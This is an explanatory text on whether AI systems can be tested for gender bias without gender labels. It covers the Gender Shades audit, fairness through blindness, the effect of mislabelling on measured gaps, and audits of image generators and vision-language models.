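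The scales also distinguish this picture from one of a blurred figure in the distance. If six annotators rated the figure 1 for masculine and 0 for feminine, and four did the reverse, the published labels would again be "masculine" with two categories and "unknown" with the extra option, but the averages would be 0.6 for masculine and 0.4 for feminine.

Averages can also hide differences between annotators. Suppose six annotators had rated the person in the suit jacket 3 and 2, and the other four had rated them 2 and 3. The averages would still be 2.6 and 2.4, but all ten would have seen much the same mixture, whereas in the table two saw a clearly masculine person and two a clearly feminine one. To preserve that difference, the dataset maker has to publish every annotator's ratings. Anyone who wants "male" and "female" labels can then recover them from those ratings in a few seconds.

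## Whether systems can be tested for unfairness without gender labels

Dataset makers who keep gender labels, under whatever name, usually say they need them to test whether a model works as well for women as for men. Anyone who wants the labels removed needs to address this argument, because much of the evidence that software is biased comes from tests that used them.

These tests rely on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a model's results separately for each group. Suppose a program that finds people in photographs misses 7 in every 100, and the photographs show equal numbers of women and men. The program might miss 7 percent of each group, or 10 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men. To distinguish these cases, a tester needs to know which people are women, or at least which look like women.

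### What "Gender Shades" found

The best-known disaggregated evaluation, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), measured the accuracy of gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the classifiers did worse on darker skin, but existing test sets contained too few dark-skinned people to show it. In one, 86 percent of the people had lighter skin.

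The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. Three annotators, including the benchmark's two creators, labelled each politician female or male from the person's name, title and photograph. They also sorted skin colour into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The creators counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

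Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, while skin type is visible in a picture. They called the two gender categories reductionist but kept them because the products they were testing had only those two outputs.

| Share misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
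| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column would not know how much error rates differed by skin type and gender. They ranged from zero for lighter-skinned men with Microsoft's classifier to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women with IBM's. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the politicians but at least 61 percent of each classifier's errors.

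The annotators' use of names and titles made the test stronger, because these contain information that a classifier can't get from a face. Annotators who had only the faces might sometimes have made the same mistake as the software, and the test would then have counted the software's answer as correct.

The labels show which people the classifiers got wrong, but not why. Some of the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were sharp and evenly lit. On these, Microsoft's classifier got every man and every lighter-skinned woman right, but misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women. The researchers suggested the cause might be facial shapes or styles of gender display that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms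 Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis that concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on classifiers' decisions.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, recounts that the companies responded to the audit by updating their systems, which substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. A follow-up audit by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found similar disparities in Amazon's software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Someone who agrees with Keyes that nobody should build gender classifiers may not see a more accurate one as progress. But the audit's figures are also some of the best evidence for withdrawing such products, and Buolamwini and Gebru could not have calculated them without gender labels.

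### Taking gender out of the picture

Some researchers have tried to make models fair by hiding gender from them, reasoning that a program that can't tell women from men can't treat them differently. This approach is called fairness through blindness. The simplest version covers the people in the pictures. In an adversarial version, one network learns to delete parts of each picture so that a second network, which sees only what is left, is less able to predict the gender label.

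Meister and colleagues trained a network of this kind on COCO and recorded which pixels it deleted. Only 23.2 percent of them were on people. The rest were in the background, where the network deleted about a fifth of all pixels on average. Much of what it deleted there could help a program recognise objects.

The split looks less lopsided given how little of a picture people occupy. Meister and colleagues' measurements suggest that one person fills about 15 percent of a COCO picture. If that held for these pictures, random deletion would have put the same share of the deleted pixels on people. The network would have deleted roughly a third of the pixels on people and a fifth of those in the background, so it did concentrate on people. It also deleted a lot of background because the background helps to predict the label.

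Other experiments by Meister and colleagues show how much one would have to remove from the pictures. They gave a classifier only a list of which of ten randomly chosen kinds of object appeared in each picture. It correctly ordered 58 percent of pairs made up of one male and one female picture, where guessing would give 50. With 30 kinds of object, it ordered 67 percent correctly. Shrinking the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels and removing the colour brought the result close to 50 percent, but at that size the shapes no longer convey much, so a model would struggle to do anything else with the pictures either.

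Blindness still requires gender labels. In the adversarial version, the guessing network learns from them, and a tester needs them to check whether the finished model still does worse on women. Meister and colleagues recommend using the labels openly, through disaggregated evaluation and fairness-aware training. They also suggest breaking results down by scene, since a model might fail on women only in certain settings.

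One fairness-aware method is to train a separate classifier for each gender. This brings back the problem that critics of gender recognition object to, because the system must assign a gender to each new person before it can choose a classifier. Disaggregated evaluation avoids this problem, since the tester needs labels only for the people in the test set.

### What wrong labels do to the result

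If some gender labels are wrong, the reliability of the measured gap depends much less on how many are wrong than on which ones.

Suppose the program that finds people misses 10 percent of 1,000 women and 4 percent of 1,000 men, and annotators mislabel a random 50 of the women as men and a random 50 of the men as women. The group labelled "women" then contains 950 women, of whom the program missed 95, and 50 men, of whom it missed 2, so its error rate is 9.7 percent. The same calculation for the group labelled "men" gives 4.3 percent. The measured gap is therefore 5.4 percentage points instead of 6.

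For two groups of equal size, with the same share *e* of each mislabelled at random, the rule is

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2*e*).

Here *e* is 0.05, so the gap shrinks by a tenth. With two men for every woman, as in COCO, it would shrink slightly more, to about 5.3 points. Random errors make unfairness look smaller than it is, but they can't create a gap where none exists, and a tester who knows the error rate can correct for them. Gender labels taken from COCO's captions rarely contradict those of annotators, so random errors would have little effect there.

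The danger is greater when annotators mislabel the same people that the program misses. Someone in a hooded coat, far from the camera at dusk, is easy to miss, and an annotator may well guess "man". In the next table, each group still has 50 wrong labels, and only the number of mislabelled women the program missed changes.

| Mislabelled women whom the program missed | Error rate, labelled women | Error rate, labelled men | Measured gap |
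|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 (random) | 9.7% | 4.3% | 5.4 points |
| 25 of 50 | 7.7% | 6.3% | 1.4 points |
| 50 of 50 | 5.2% | 8.8% | −3.6 points |

In the last row the program seems to do worse on men, although it misses women two and a half times as often. Letting annotators answer "unknown" prevents wrong guesses, but a tester who then leaves out the people labeled "unknown" also leaves out many of the program's failures. The tester should report the error rate for that group as well.

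Tests of gender classifiers are even more vulnerable to labeling errors, because the classifier's answers are scored against the labels. If an annotator and a classifier both mistake a woman for a man, the classifier's answer is counted as correct. For example, the commercial classifier used to filter the actors' pictures for *Turning a Blind Eye* would have scored perfectly on the pictures that remained.

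### A small group inside a large one

Disaggregated evaluation can also hide a high error rate in a small group. In the 2019 audit of commercial classifiers, the four services misclassified an average of 2.4 percent of the #man pictures and 29.5 percent of the #transman pictures. Suppose one man in 200 is trans, roughly in line with the census of England and Wales. A test set of 1,000 men would include five trans men. At the audit's rates, the error rate for all the men would be about 2.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent without the trans men. Even if a classifier got all five wrong, the overall rate would be only 2.9 percent.

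To measure an error rate of about 30 percent to within five points, a tester needs roughly 320 people. A random sample would need about 65,000 men to include 320 trans men. Even then, labels for perceived gender wouldn't identify them. A tester who wants to know how a model treats trans people has to look for them specifically and rely on what they say about themselves, as the 2019 audit did with hashtags.

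### Audits of newer models

Auditors now also test image generators and vision-language models, and many use labels for perceived gender. Balestri compared two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as of January 2026. He gave both generators four prompts that did not specify gender, 400 times each, and used a free face-analysis program to label the 3,200 images.

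| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Balestri treats the program's output as "perceived presentation", though it is the program's guess at what people would perceive. This hardly matters for the comparison, because plausible errors are too small to explain the 64-point difference between the generators. If the program had mistaken one woman in ten for a man and never the reverse, the true share of women in GPT's pictures would be about 33 percent instead of 29.

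Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, also found that generators differ in which gender they favour. Two Stable Diffusion models favoured men, and Meta's Emu was more balanced. OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women, though they had expected it to favour men. They noticed that OpenAI was rewriting their prompts before generating the pictures, which may explain the result.

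Audits that look for small gaps need more care. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* compares how often six vision-language models make mistakes about masculine-looking and feminine-looking people. The largest gaps were on VISOGENDER, a test in which the model must choose "his" or "her". On pictures of one person at work, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for feminine-looking people, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 13 points higher for masculine-looking people.

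All six models had gaps below two points when they wrote captions for COCO pictures. The scoring is probably part of the reason, because a caption that mentions no gender counts as correct. A model that always wrote "person" would have no gap. That may be the right way to score captions, but a small gap can then come from leaving out gender instead of from equal accuracy.

The researchers also report that the bias of three models changed direction between COCO and another captioning dataset, and they warn against judging a model on one dataset. The warning is sensible, and the results on pronouns support it, but the reversal in captioning is weak evidence. The second dataset had 119 pictures of each gender, and the gap for each of the three models there was 0.84 points, which is equivalent to one picture.

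The same audit tested whether examples in the prompt change the bias. Eight example pictures of feminine-looking people, with their captions, turned MiniCPM's gap of 27.5 points against feminine-looking people into one of 27.2 points against masculine-looking people. No such effect appeared when the models answered general questions about pictures. In that task the gender labels were used only to sort the pictures into groups, not to decide which answers were correct. Labels for perceived gender are easiest to defend in this role, and harder to defend when the test marks "her" as the correct word for a stranger.

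### Which substitutes suit which questions

Testers have several alternatives to asking annotators how someone looks.

| Question | What is enough to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a model work as well for people who look feminine as for people who look masculine? | annotators' labels for perceived gender |
| Does it work as well for trans and non-binary people? | people's own accounts, with enough people in each group |
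| Which visible feature goes with its failures? | labels for hair, headscarves, make-up and so on |
| Does a generator draw women differently from men? | gender words in the prompt |
| What does a generator draw when nobody mentions gender? | clustering for the broad pattern, annotators' labels for a percentage |

The datasets that Meta and Sony built by paying participants have self-reported labels, so a tester can compare women with men without anyone guessing their gender. Meta's dataset also separates cisgender from trans participants. But if one participant in 200 were trans, Meta's 5,567 people would include only about 28 trans people and Sony's 1,981 about 10. With 28 people, a measured error rate of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The participants also agreed to provide their pictures, so a model that does well on these datasets may still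 do badly on pictures of a crowded street.

Self-reported labels are necessary when a system receives more than a picture. Whatever a trans woman looks like in her photograph, a hiring program that reads reference letters could penalise her for her former name, as some employers did in the German experiment.

*FACET* labels hair type, facial hair, headscarves and tattoos as well as perceived gender, which allows much more specific tests. Their results are more useful to a developer than a general finding that a program works worse for some group. For example, when a standard person-detection program had to draw only a rough box around each person, it found about 98 percent of people with dreadlocks, whether their skin was lighter or darker. When the box had to fit closely, it found 94.8 percent of those with lighter skin and 85.7 percent of those with darker skin.

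Testing a model on separate features can't replace comparing groups, however. A model might do slightly worse on long hair, on make-up and on small faces, and the combined effect on women could be large even if each gap looks harmless. To notice this, someone would have to know which people are women, or look like women. A visible feature may also not be the cause of the errors. "Gender Shades" sorted people by skin type, but skin type may not have been what misled the classifiers.

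When testing an image generator, the tester can state the gender in the prompt instead of inferring it. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked four generators for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations. They started each pair of pictures from the same random noise so that only the gender word differed. A vision-language model then described each picture, with instructions to write "the person" and never infer gender.

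In the generated images, men tended to be doing the job, while women were more often posing or idle. This difference disappeared when the prompt named no occupation. The generators gave men the tools of the trade, such as a hose or a gavel, and also unrequested watches and glasses. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, with average differences of 1.8 to 9.1 years. Counting the men and women would not have revealed these differences, because the generators nearly always drew the gender requested.

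Chakraborty and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by having the generator follow an average of the "man" and "woman" prompts in its first steps, when it sets the layout. This removed 79 to 97 percent of the gap in posture, activity and objects. They used CLIP to check that the pictures still showed the requested gender, so the method again relied on inferred gender. A woman drawn without conventionally feminine features could fail that check even if she was what the user wanted.

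Marin-Llobet and colleagues avoided labelling people by testing models on faceless figures with no visible gender, which the models mostly classified as male. Tests like this can show which gender a model defaults to, but not whether it is less accurate for real women.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) argue that generated people have no gender to label, so they compared pictures with one another. They had three image generators draw people from 68 prompts that combined four gender terms ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person") with 17 terms for ethnicity. A program sorted the 2,040 pictures into 24 clusters by similarity. The researchers then generated pictures for 146 occupations and recorded which cluster each picture fell into.

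Forty percent of the occupation pictures fell into the largest cluster, whose own pictures came mostly from prompts for white people that specified "man" or no gender. About a quarter fell into clusters in which "woman" was prominent. Luccioni and colleagues compared these shares with US employment figures. In the fifth of occupations closest to gender balance, women hold 47 percent of the jobs, but only 32 percent of the pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion and 6 percent of those from DALL-E 2 fell into the "woman" clusters.

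This method avoids putting a gender label on any single picture, but the meaning of each cluster still depends on gender words in the prompts. A picture counts towards the "woman" clusters if it resembles the pictures generated from prompts containing "woman". If a generator drew women engineers who looked nothing like its usual women, the method would undercount them. Several of the "woman" clusters also contained many pictures from prompts for non-binary people, so the share of women is approximate.

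Luccioni and colleagues also ran a more ordinary test, using a captioning model to describe each of the same pictures. It used gendered words in almost 98 percent of its captions and never used "non-binary". Women were mentioned in 38 percent of the gendered captions for the first Stable Diffusion model's pictures and 20 percent of those for DALL-E 2's. By both methods, the generators drew too few women and DALL-E 2 was the worst, so for that question the main benefit of the clusters was that the researchers did not have to label individuals.

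Clustering is more useful for finding biases that nobody thought to look for. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) presents a tool that automatically selects criteria for sorting pictures of each occupation. Its results matched people's judgments about the direction of a bias 72.3 percent of the time. *SCALEX* (2025) applies clustering to a generator's internal representations instead of its pictures. With either approach, a person or a program still has to interpret a cluster to identify it as consisting of women.

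### Counting who appears on screen

Researchers who count women in films, news or advertisements want a total rather than an error rate. To estimate how many characters viewers would take for women, they can count labels for perceived gender directly. To find out how many women the producers hired, they need cast records or the performers' own accounts, since a woman may play a man.

Automatic counting introduces a further bias. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites a Pew Research Center study in which every gender classifier was more accurate for one gender than for the other, even though researchers trained each one on equal numbers of women and men.

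A classifier's errors can make it understate the share of women where they are common and overstate it where they are rare. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 percent of women and 98 percent of men. In 1,000 faces of which 400 are women, it will count 360 of the women correctly and add 12 of the 600 men by mistake, for a total of 372, which is too low. In 1,000 faces of which 100 are women, it will count 90 of them and add 18 men, for a total of 108, which is too high.

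A researcher who knows how accurate a classifier is on women and on men can calculate the true share of women, provided that the classifier is as accurate on the pictures being counted as on those used to test it. That condition is hard to meet for a historical archive. If the classifier tends to label women with short hair as men, a decade in which short hair was fashionable will appear to have had fewer women on screen than it really did.
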